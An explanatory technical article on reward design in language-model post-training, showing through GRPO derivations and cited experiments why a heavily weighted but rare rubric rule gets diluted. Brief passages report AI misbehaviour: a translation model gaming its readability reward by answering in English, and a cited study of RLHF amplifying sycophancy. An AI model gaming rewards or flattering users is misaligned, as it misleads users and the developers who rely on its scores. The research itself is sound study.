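# Summing rule scores or learning a preference model: how a heavily weighted behaviour gets diluted in reward design

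## How does a set of behavioural rules become a training signal?

A large language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of documents. Developers then turn it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions, in a phase called post-training. Part of this phase is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. The score is called the reward, and reward design means deciding how to compute it.

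Developers usually want a response to meet several requirements, such as being correct, staying under a length limit, citing the document the user supplied and acknowledging what the document leaves unanswered. The training algorithm needs a single number for each response, so a common approach is to score each requirement separately and add up the scores, with larger weights on the requirements that matter more. Sometimes a behaviour with a large weight still barely appears in the trained model. Dilution here means that a requirement has less influence on what the model learns than its share of the weights suggests.

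### From a response to a reward

A rule is a behavioural requirement that a response can meet or fail. Other terms for it in papers are criterion, objective and rubric item. A rubric is the list of rules that applies to a response, usually with a weight for each. Some developers use the same rubric for all prompts, and others write a new one for each prompt.

A grader is the model or program that scores a response on a rule. A few lines of code can check a length limit, but the grader for a rule such as "explains the main risk of the treatment" is usually another language model. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) contains a template for this kind of grading. One model breaks the user's prompt into criteria, and a judge model then receives the response with one criterion at a time and marks that criterion yes, part or no. The template specifies that the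 criteria should overlap little, so that the judge does not deduct points twice for one mistake.

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the response. If there are $K$ rules, $s_k(x,y)$ is the grader's score on rule $k$ (1 for met, 0 for failed, sometimes a value in between) and $w_k$ is the weight of that rule, then the weighted sum is

$$R(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s_k(x,y).$$

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the basic form of a rubric reward as the sum of the weights of the criteria a response meets. If a rubric gives correct citations a weight of 3, and length and tone a weight of 1 each, a response with correct citations and a good tone that runs too long gets 3 + 1 = 4 out of 5. Some developers divide this sum by the total weight, as Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) do in *Rubrics as Rewards*, so that rewards are comparable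 between prompts with long and short rubrics. Dividing doesn't change the ranking of responses to the same prompt.

Summing rule scores discards information. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that different patterns of verdicts can produce the same reward. With ten rules of weight 1, 252 patterns give a score of 5, and the training algorithm cannot distinguish between them.

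### From a reward to an update

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt $x$, the policy $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, with parameters $\theta$, assigns a probability to every possible response $y$. Responses are sampled at random, so the same prompt yields different responses on different tries. Some meet more rules than others, and reinforcement learning uses these differences to update the policy.

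Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, makes the comparison explicit. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it for training on mathematics problems. The algorithm samples $G$ responses to one prompt, which form the group, and computes a reward for each. It then converts every reward $R_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

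The advantage measures how far a response's reward lies above or below its group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. Suppose four responses earn rewards of 4, 5, 6 and 9. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.87, so the advantages are about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. The response with a reward of 6 may have met several rules, but it does not push the policy in either direction because its reward is exactly average. Adding 100 points to every reward, or multiplying every weight in the rubric by ten, would leave all four advantages unchanged, because they depend only on the relative sizes of the differences within the group.

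An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a separate model that estimates the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the memory the extra model would occupy, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

The update itself is simple in outline. Leaving out some safeguards, the algorithm moves the parameters in the direction

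$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes response $y_i$ more probable. A positive advantage moves the policy in that direction and a negative one moves it the opposite way, with larger advantages moving it further. When graders score the finished response, every token (a word or part of a word) receives the same advantage. So if a response scores well because it cites a source well, training also reinforces its greeting, length and mistakes. Over many groups, the effects of these incidental features tend to cancel, while the effects of features that regularly accompany a high reward accumulate. A behaviour must appear often enough for this averaging to reinforce it.

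There are two safeguards. The first limits how far one batch of responses can move the policy. Let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the probability of token $t$ in response $i$ under the updated policy, divided by its probability under the policy that produced the response. The full GRPO objective is then

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

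Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once the ratio has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in the direction the advantage favours.

The last term is the drift penalty. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the current policy has moved away from it:

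$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The penalty keeps the policy from producing strange text that happens to score well. It also discourages new behaviour. The ratio inside the logarithm is large for responses that the starting model almost never wrote, so the penalty is larger for making a rare behaviour common than for making a common behaviour slightly more common. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty; Shao and colleagues used 0.04, with 64 responses for each question.

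Current recipes still compare responses within a group but treat much of the rest as optional. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) use a related algorithm, CISPO, without a drift penalty. They calculate the advantage as the reward minus the group mean and don't divide it by the standard deviation. They also drop every group whose responses all earned the same reward, which loses no reward signal because every advantage in such a group is zero.

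### Learning the score from comparisons

A developer can also get a reward without writing down any weights. People, or another language model, choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. The developer then trains a preference model on many of these choices. The model gives each response a score, and it is trained to score the preferred response in each pair higher than the other. Many papers call it a reward model.

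The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the preference model's score, the probability that a judge prefers response $A$ to response $B$ is

$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Training adjusts the preference model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under this formula. As in GRPO, only differences between scores matter, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing. Shao and colleagues mention this similarity as a reason group comparison suits preference models. In the training loop, $r(x,y)$ replaces $R(x,y)$, and the rest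 stays the same.

*Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on post-training describes how developers gather such comparisons. An early interface for Anthropic's Claude models had an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, so annotators had to prefer one response. Almost everyone reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards how strong the preference was. Developers can also build comparisons automatically, for example by labelling a correct solution to a mathematics problem as better than an incorrect one. For instruction following, they can prompt a model once with a constraint ("respond in all lowercase") and once without it, then label the response that obeys the constraint as the better one.

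A rubric can give a rule an explicit weight, such as 5, but a preference model learns only from past choices. According to Lambert, those choices combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length into one number, along with the annotator's culture and the interface they happened to use. An annotator who cares a great deal about one behaviour can express this only by choosing responses that show it, when such responses come up.

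### Why developers use many rules at once

One rule can be enough for a mathematics problem with a known answer. Open-ended work such as medical advice or a business memo has no answer key, so for years developers used preference models for it. This has begun to change. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it dropped conventional preference models for tasks that are hard to verify. It instead uses rubric-guided training data and a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in text before giving a score. DeepSeek trains the policy itself to do this judging.

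Shan and Shao give two reasons for using rubrics, both directly relevant to weights: a developer can see why a response scored badly, and can change the emphasis on one aspect of quality without collecting new comparisons. Rubrics also suit GRPO because they allow partial credit. On the benchmark in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), where each task has many small criteria, the strongest model met every criterion on only 40.4% of tasks, and five models did so on fewer than 5%. If a response earned 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise, most groups from a weak model would consist entirely of zeros, and the model would learn nothing from them. Partial credit distinguishes a response that met nine criteria from one that met six.

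Mehta and Chen, who work at Surge AI, the company that built their training data, give a current example. They train Nemotron 3.5 Super, an open model from NVIDIA, on requests that each come with an expert-written list of yes-or-no rules. A judge model grades the whole list in one call. With $c$ for the share of rules that the response met, and $a$ equal to 1 if it met all of them and 0 otherwise, the reward is

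$$\frac{c+0.5\,a}{1.5}.$$

With ten rules, a response that meets nine gets 0.6 and one that meets all ten gets 1. The last rule met, whichever it is, therefore adds 0.4, six times as much as each of the other nine. After training, the share of ComplexConstraints tasks on which the model met every criterion rose from 27.3% to 35.5%. Surge AI built that benchmark too, but on IFBench, an instruction-following test from another group, the share of constraints met also rose, from 72.3% to 76.8%. These gains are decent evidence that rubric rewards work overall, but little evidence about any single rule, because the total could rise even if the model never learned that rule.

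NVIDIA's recipe combines rules with comparisons. To train the chat specialist described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA uses a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed response from another model, Gemma 4 31B-it. The reward is the mean of the scores on separate rubrics rather than one overall score. A mean is a weighted sum with equal weights, so this design also raises the question of how much each rule actually influences the reward.

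### A heavy rule among ten light ones

Suppose a developer trains an assistant on eleven rules. The heavy rule, which matters much more than the others, has a weight of 5 and requires the response to state how sure the model is of its main claim. The ten light rules have a weight of 1 each and cover things like answering in the user's language, opening with the answer and keeping to a length limit. Before training, 1% of the policy's responses meet the heavy rule and half meet any given light rule, with each rule met independently of the others. The graders make no mistakes, and GRPO compares eight responses to each prompt.

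The rubric and group sizes are realistic: Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics have 7 to 20 rules per prompt, and *MatrixReward* (2026) uses GRPO with weighted rubrics and groups of eight. The assumptions of independence and perfect graders are simplifications. In practice, a response that does well on one rule often does well on others.

The weights add up to 15, so the heavy rule accounts for a third of the total and each light rule for a fifteenth. A response that meets only the heavy rule scores the same as one that meets five light rules. A reader of the rubric would expect the model to learn the heavy rule first, or at least to learn it well.

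Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO*, a study of GRPO with several rewards at once, that when objectives differ greatly in difficulty, the model often optimises for the easiest one regardless of the developer's weights. Yazdani and colleagues draw a distinction that suggests why. A rule's fixed points express how much it should count, not how strongly it separates the responses the policy currently produces. A rule with a third of the weight supplies a third of the points a perfect response could earn, but the update depends on differences among eight actual responses, and in most groups of eight, no response meets the heavily weighted rule.

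## How much influence does a rule's weight buy?

Few groups contain a response that meets the heavy rule, but a rare success can earn a large advantage, so we cannot use rarity alone to predict how fast the policy learns the rule. A short derivation gives the growth of each rule for a small update.

### The effect of one small update

Let $p_k$ be the share of the policy's responses that meet rule $k$. Consider an idealised update that multiplies the probability of every response by $e^{\eta R(x,y)}$ and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

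$$\pi_\eta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta R(x,y)}}{Z_\eta},\qquad Z_\eta=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{\eta R(x,y)}\big].$$

The number $\eta$ sets the size of the update. If one response scores a point more than another, its probability grows by a factor of $e^\eta$ relative to the other's. The formula also gives the exact policy that maximises the reward minus a KL penalty of strength $1/\eta$ for moving away from the current policy.

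After the update, the share of responses that meet rule $k$ is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[s_k e^{\eta R}]/Z_\eta$. Differentiating this fraction with the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{d p_k}{d\eta}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[s_k R]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[s_k]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[R]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\eta}(s_k,R).$$

So a small update changes the share by about $\eta$ times the covariance between the rule's score and the total reward. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) use this step to prove Proposition A.2 in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. Their proposition is about the overall quality of responses, and their training experiments are about judging criteria one at a time, but the algebra works for any bounded quantity, including the score on a single rule. They present the result as a description of the mechanism, not a guarantee for practical GRPO training.

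The reward is a weighted sum, so the covariance splits into one term for the rule itself and one for each of the others:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s_k,R)=w_k\,\mathrm{Var}(s_k)+\sum_{j\neq k} w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_k,s_j).$$

A rule that a response either meets or fails has a variance of $p_k(1-p_k)$, where $p_k$ is the share of responses that meet it. The variance peaks at 0.25 when half the responses meet the rule and falls to zero when all or none do. The weight multiplies this variance, so a rule that almost all or almost no responses meet can have little influence even if its weight is large.

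The remaining terms measure how often rules go together. If responses that meet rule $k$ also tend to meet other rewarded rules, rule $k$ spreads faster than its own weight would make it, and it can spread even with a weight of zero. If those responses tend to lose points on other rules, it spreads more slowly or declines. In the running example the rules are independent, so these terms are all zero.

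### A third of the weight, a tenth of the variance

The heavy rule's score has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. With a weight of 5, its first-step growth is 5 × 0.0099, or about 0.05. A light rule has a variance of 0.25 and a weight of 1, so its growth is 0.25, five times as much. With $\eta$ = 0.1, the share of responses that meet a light rule rises from 50% to about 52.5%, while the heavy rule's share rises from 1% to about 1.5%. The heavy rule would need a weight of about 25 to gain as many percentage points as a light rule.

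Another way to measure influence is by each rule's share of the variance in the reward. A rule contributes $w_k s_k$ points, with variance $w_k^2\,p_k(1-p_k)$. For the heavy rule, this variance is 25 × 0.0099 = 0.2475. The ten light rules contribute 0.25 each, so the total is 2.7475.

| Rule | Share of weight | Variance of its points | Share of reward variance | First-step growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
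| Heavy rule, at 1% of responses | 33% | 0.2475 | 9% | 0.05 |
| One light rule, at 50% | 7% | 0.25 | 9% | 0.25 |
| Heavy rule, if it were at 50% | 33% | 6.25 | 71% | 1.25 |

At its starting rate, the heavy rule accounts for no more of the variance in reward than one light rule does. If half the responses met it, the same weight would account for 71% of the variance. The rubric is the same in both cases, so determining a rule's influence also requires knowing what the policy currently does.

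Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the corresponding result for GRPO's advantages. In very large groups, the correlation between the points from rule $k$ and the advantage is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w_k s_k)+\sum_{j\ne k}\mathrm{Cov}(w_k s_k,\,w_j s_j)}{\mathrm{std}(R)\,\mathrm{std}(w_k s_k)}.$$

When the rules are independent, this is the square root of the rule's share of the variance. It comes to 0.30 for both the heavy rule and each light rule.

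They first tested the prediction on a toy problem in which a policy repeatedly chose among 50 options. Each of three rewards was the hidden value of the chosen option plus noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. They also subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second. With groups of eight, GRPO learned the two less variable rewards slowly or not at all. The test shows that a widely varying reward can hinder learning of the others, but because the variance came from noise, it does not test a rare behaviour.

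Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiment is closer to ordinary training. They trained language models to translate English into Japanese with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for readability, and added them together. The readability scores varied more. After GRPO training, Llama-3.2-3B's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English. When the researchers rescaled each reward by its own standard deviation within the group, accuracy ended at 0.66 and readability at 0.69. Only the scaling differed between the two runs, which is good evidence that the difference in variance caused the first result.

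### What groups of eight contain

The covariance formula averages over every response the policy could write, but GRPO compares only eight at a time. The probability that none of the eight meets the heavy rule is $0.99^8$, or 92.3%, so only about 7.7% of groups contain a response that does. For a light rule, 99.2% of groups contain at least one response that meets it and one that doesn't.

Studies of mathematics and coding, where the reward is a single pass-or-fail score, use the same arithmetic. The responses in a group all pass or all fail with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$, and the policy then learns nothing from that group. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) applies the formula to a model whose success rate had dropped to 2% and finds that about 85% of groups of eight carry no gradient. *DRIFT* (2026) uses it to choose problems of medium difficulty,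 with success rates between 20% and 80%, where at least 83.2% of groups contain both outcomes.

A weighted sum hides the problem because the light rules still produce different rewards in a group without a heavy success. The advantages are therefore not zero, and training proceeds normally. A filter that drops groups with identical rewards, like the one Mehta and Chen use, would keep nearly all of these groups. A developer watching the average reward would see it rise, even though more than nine in ten groups contained no information about the heavy rule.

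The small covariance already accounts for the many groups without a heavy success, so they shouldn't be counted as a second penalty. If the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, with no division by the standard deviation, the expected update is the covariance multiplied by $1-1/G$. That factor appears in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025). With eight responses it is 7/8 for every rule, whatever its weight. The few groups with a heavy success produce updates large enough to make up for the rest, and 0.05 is the average over both kinds of group.

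The small sample makes training on the heavy rule less reliable. Among 800 responses to 100 prompts, about eight meet the heavy rule and about 400 meet any given light rule. Nearly every group with a heavy success has exactly one, so training also reinforces that response's incidental features. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) formalises this for pass-or-fail rewards: the signal-to-noise ratio of GRPO's update increases with the number of successes in the group, and with one success there is nothing to average over. Larger groups help; with 64 responses each, the number Shao and colleagues used, about 47% of groups would contain a heavy success.

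### Where extra weight stops helping

If a weight of 5 is too small, raising it to 50 is much less effective than it looks, because dividing by the group's standard deviation offsets much of the increase.

Suppose that one response in a group of eight meets the heavy rule, which has weight $w$. Suppose also that this response is average on the light rules, and that the points from the light rules have a variance of 2.5 within the group, the same as across the policy's responses in general. The response's reward is then $7w/8$ above the group mean. But the heavy rule also adds $7w^2/64$ to the variance of the rewards, and the advantage is

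$$A=\frac{\tfrac{7}{8}\,w}{\sqrt{2.5+\tfrac{7}{64}\,w^2}}.$$

At weight 5 this gives an advantage of roughly 1.9, at weight 10 about 2.4, and at weight 50 about 2.6. As $w$ grows, the 2.5 becomes negligible and $w$ cancels, so the advantage approaches $\sqrt{7}\approx 2.65$. This is the largest advantage any response in a group of eight can have, and the same one a lone success would have if the heavy rule were the only rule. In general, when $k$ of $G$ responses succeed on a single pass-or-fail reward, each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$.

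The extra weight also reduces the influence of the other rules in that group. At weight 5, one additional light point adds 0.44 to a response's advantage. At weight 50 it adds only 0.06, because the standard deviation has grown from 2.3 to 16.6. Multiplying the heavy rule's weight by ten raises the lone response's advantage by less than 40% and nearly erases the differences in advantage among the other seven responses.

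Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) examine this denominator in *CorrGRPO*. The variance of the summed reward is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of weighted rule scores, so a reward on a large scale can account for almost all of it. In their example with four responses and three rewards, one reward's variance makes up 91.1% of the sum. They also note that the relative weights within a group stay intact, because every response in the group shares the denominator. The weight is diluted between groups. A group with a success on the heavily weighted rule has a larger standard deviation, so GRPO scales its whole update down compared with groups that have no such success.

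In the running example, the within-group covariance between meeting the heavy rule and the advantage, averaged over all groups, is about 0.02, against about 0.14 for a light rule. Raising the heavy weight without limit would increase the heavy rule's covariance only to about 0.026. In the first steps of GRPO, therefore, no weight can make compliance with the heavy rule rise as fast, in percentage points, as compliance with a light one.

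This ceiling comes from the division, so it does not apply to recipes that only subtract the mean. There, the expected growth stays proportional to the weight, and a weight of 25 really would put the heavy rule level with a light one. But the updates are noisier. With a weight of 50, a lone success would have an advantage of about 44 in a batch where most advantages lie between −3 and 3. The policy would learn mostly from a handful of responses in that batch, and it would pick up their accidental features too.

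### The case against inevitable dilution

All of this concerns small steps from the starting point. The objective itself gives a much more favourable picture of the heavy rule.

Suppose that training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model, and that it succeeds completely. As Vojnovic and Yun recall, the best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

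This is the idealised update from before, starting at the reference model and with $\eta=1/\beta$. Since $R$ is a sum, the exponential is a product with one factor per rule. If the rules are independent under the reference model, the factors separate and each rule moves by itself:

$$\log\frac{p_k^*}{1-p_k^*}=\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}+\frac{w_k}{\beta}.$$

The left side is the log-odds of meeting the rule, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of success to the probability of failure. With $\beta$ = 1, the heavy rule's log-odds rise by 5. Its odds were 1 to 99, and multiplying them by $e^5\approx 148$ gives about 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. The other rules don't appear in the formula, so the heavy rule reaches 60% whether there are ten light rules or a thousand.

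A light rule's log-odds rise by 1, which takes it from 50% to 73%. At the optimum, then, the heavy rule gains 59 percentage points and a light rule gains 23, the reverse of the order that the first step suggests. Both results follow from the same formula. A growth of $w_k\,p_k(1-p_k)$ in probability is a growth of exactly $w_k$ in log-odds, and near 1% even a large change in log-odds is a small change in probability. The gains come later:

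| $1/\beta$ | Heavy rule | Light rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 2.7% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 62% |
| 1 | 60% | 73% |
| 1.5 | 95% | 82% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 88% |

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the exact version of the covariance result for any yes-or-no behaviour, though its subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. The total shift is proportional to $p(1-p)$ times how much higher the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ is among responses with the behaviour than among those without it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conclude that amplification nearly vanishes when $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, as when a model is confident of its answer whatever the user believes. But they also observe that a few rare responses with extremely high rewards can dominate the average of $e^{R/\beta}$. This second effect helps the heavy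 rule, whose $p(1-p)$ is only 0.0099, because $e^5$ is large enough to make up for it.

### Dividing by the total weight

The heavy rule's 60% share assumes that the sum is left undivided. If the developer divides the reward by the total weight of 15 and keeps $\beta$ at 1, the heavy rule's log-odds rise by only 5/15, and its share goes from 1% to about 1.4%. Light rules reach 51.7% instead of 73%. Dividing the reward by 15 has the same effect as making the drift penalty 15 times as strong, so the rise in log-odds shrinks by the same factor for every rule.

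Division also makes the heavy rule's influence depend on the number of rules. With ninety-five light rules, the total weight would be 100 and the heavy rule's log-odds would rise by 0.05. Each minor rule a developer adds to a divided sum therefore weakens the heavy rule, even if the two are unrelated. Reducing $\beta$ by the same factor as the reward restores the original optimum exactly.

At the values of $\beta$ developers use, the effect may be too small to notice. At $\beta$ = 0.04, the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*, the heavy rule still reaches about 98% at this optimum with the divided sum. The division does not affect GRPO with its usual normalisation, because its advantages do not depend on the scale of the rewards. Vojnovic and Yun describe this normalisation as an effective penalty of $\beta$ times the reward's standard deviation, which changes in proportion to the reward scale.

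For this reason GRPO does not converge to the exponential formula above. Vojnovic and Yun work out its stationary policies, which further training would leave unchanged. For a question with two possible answers and very large groups, the better answer ends up with a probability of at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$, which is 99.8% at $\beta$ = 0.04. The bound holds for any nonzero starting probability. So for a policy trained on the heavy rule alone, a starting rate of one in a million would lead to the same final rate as one in a hundred.

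Those two cases differ in training when responses are sampled in groups of eight. If the chance of success is one in a million per response, a run would need 125,000 groups on average to produce one success. The optimum is calculated from the rewards of all possible responses, whereas actual training uses only the responses that the policy generates.

### Why training can stop short of the optimum

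Even with unlimited samples, an ordinary gradient step disadvantages rare behaviour compared with the idealised update. *F-GRPO* (2026), a study of how GRPO neglects rare correct solutions, analyses a policy with a separate adjustable score, or logit, for each response. One step changes a response's logit in proportion to both the response's probability and its reward. The idealised update lacks the probability factor, so it raises a rare and a common response by the same ratio when their rewards are equal.

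A very simple policy shows how much this can matter. It has one parameter for each rule in the running example, the rule's log-odds, and follows the exact gradient of the expected reward. The log-odds of rule $k$ then rise at the rate $w_k\,p_k(1-p_k)$, so its probability rises at $w_k\,[p_k(1-p_k)]^2$, in which the variance is squared. The heavy rule's probability initially rises at a rate of about 0.0005 and a light rule's at 0.0625, nearly 130 times as fast. By the time the light rules have reached 90%, the heavy rule is at about 2.8%. The heavy rule does eventually start to rise quickly, because nothing in this model holds it back, but a developer who stopped training when the average reward levelled off could easily conclude that the weight had done nothing. A language model does not have a separate parameter for each rule, so the figures illustrate the tendency and do not predict a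 real run.

In a real model, the same parameters produce the responses to every prompt. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied how this affects a behaviour that is rewarded on some prompts but not others. They trained a tiny transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted the right answer and one designated wrong answer for each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. At the exact optimum with a drift penalty, the share of rewarded responses that were wrong should have stayed at its starting level of 0.128 in every condition.

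The share fell to 0.025 when each wrong answer counted on only one problem, because that answer was penalised on the other 63 and the penalty carried over through the shared parameters. When the same wrong answer counted on all 64 problems, the share averaged 0.160, but the ten runs varied too much for this to be a clear rise. With the learning rate three times as high, the share rose clearly in all ten runs. Using a separate copy of the model for each problem removed the dependence on sharing, as the theory predicts.

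The wrong answers in this experiment are an undesired behaviour, but the same mechanism applies to behaviours the developer wants. When a heavy rule applies to every prompt, each success can make similar successes more likely on other prompts. If a heavy rule appears in only a few prompt-specific rubrics, though, training on all the other prompts can make the behaviour less likely when it lowers the score there. The rule's weight in those few rubrics doesn't indicate how large that effect will be.

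## Why can a larger weight fail to produce the behaviour?

In theory, a weight loses influence when the policy rarely shows the behaviour or when other rewards vary more. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA changed the weights in real training runs and measured how much the model's behaviour changed. They also proposed Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), a different way of turning several rewards into advantages. Several later methods build on GDPO or compete with it.

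### Normalising after or before adding

GRPO adds up the rewards for each response and then normalises the totals. Suppose a group has two responses, scored on two rules worth one point each. If one response meets neither rule and the other meets one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the other meets both, the totals are 0 and 2. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, so the advantages are −1 and +1 in both cases, as they are for totals of 1 and 2. (Liu and colleagues give ±0.71 because they use the sample standard deviation, which is larger in small groups.) GRPO therefore reduces the six possible pairs of totals to two outcomes, either −1 and +1 or zero for both responses.

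GDPO reverses the order. It normalises the scores on each rule within the group, multiplies them by the weights and only then adds them up:

$$A_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{s_k(x,y_i)-\mathrm{mean}(s_k)}{\mathrm{std}(s_k)}.$$

If the two responses differ on one rule, the advantages are still −1 and +1. If one response meets both rules and the other meets neither, the advantages are −2 and +2, so the better response is reinforced more strongly. GDPO then normalises the advantages again across the whole batch of prompts, so that updates don't grow with the number of rules. Without this step, some runs failed to converge.

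Liu and colleagues also argue that GDPO can produce a training signal in a group where all totals are equal. In their example, two responses meet only the first rule and a third meets only the second. This example doesn't work, because each response's normalised scores on the two rules are equal and opposite, so they cancel. It can work with three rules. If two responses meet only the first rule, a third meets only the second and a fourth meets only the third, GRPO gives all four an advantage of zero. GDPO gives about −0.15 to the first two responses and +0.15 to the other two.

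GDPO favours those two responses because it gives rarer successes more weight. Meeting rule $k$ always adds $w_k$ points to the summed reward in GRPO, whereas in GDPO it raises the advantage by $w_k/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the share of the group that meets the rule. This increase is $2w_k$ when half the group meets the rule and about $3w_k$ when one response in eight does.

Other researchers had already normalised rewards separately. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara and colleagues) rescales them in much the same way, and *Multi-GRPO* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to image generators, with separate rewards for the accuracy of text in the image, colour and visual quality.

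### What happened to the format rule

The first experiment trained two Qwen2.5-Instruct models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, to call external software tools. A format reward was 1 if the response had the required structure and 0 otherwise. A correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names and parameters matched a reference. Training lasted 100 steps with groups of four, and Liu and colleagues averaged five runs per method. On a public test of tool calling, the smaller model scored as follows:

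| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both accuracy and format. For the larger model, accuracy was 40.9% with GDPO and 39.2% with GRPO, and the two were almost level on format. GRPO also did well for a method said to dilute rules. The model rarely used the right format at the start but learned to use it in about three quarters of its responses, even though the format reward had a sixth of the range of the correctness reward.

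The 0% is more surprising because subtracting the group mean without dividing removes the limit on a heavy rule's advantage, which might be expected to help. In training, this variant reached about the same correctness reward as GDPO, but its format reward never rose. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to instability.

The scales of the two rewards suggest a more specific cause, although no experiment has isolated it. If only the format varies in a group of four responses and one gets it right, that response has an advantage of 0.75 without division by the group's standard deviation. If instead one response gets full marks for its tool calls and the other three get the minimum, the best response has an advantage of 4.5. Dividing by the standard deviation would make both advantages 1.73. Removing that step therefore lets large differences in correctness count up to six times as much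 as differences in format.

### The easier rule is learned first

For the experiment on weights, Liu and colleagues used mathematics problems and gave 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. They trained several models for 500 steps with groups of 16. The smallest, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, reached almost the full length reward within about 100 steps with both GRPO and GDPO, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more with GDPO than with GRPO, and with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

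Suppose a developer cares more about correct answers than short ones. Liu and colleagues kept the correctness weight at 1 and reduced the length weight in separate runs of the larger DeepSeek-R1-7B. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so reducing the length weight to 0.25 is the same as making correctness four times as heavy. The table shows the results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Before training, 85.6% of the model's AIME responses were over the length limit and 55.4% had the right answer.

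| Length weight | GRPO: over the limit | GRPO: correct | GDPO: over the limit | GDPO: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 50.2% | 0.2% | 53.1% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 51.2% | 1.5% | 54.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 52.1% | 0.8% | 53.8% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 53.3% | 3.9% | 54.7% |

Reducing the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit. The rate rose clearly only at 0.25, and even then more than 95% of responses were within the limit. With GRPO, accuracy rose as the length weight fell, but only by 3.1 points in total, or about one of the 30 problems in a year's AIME.

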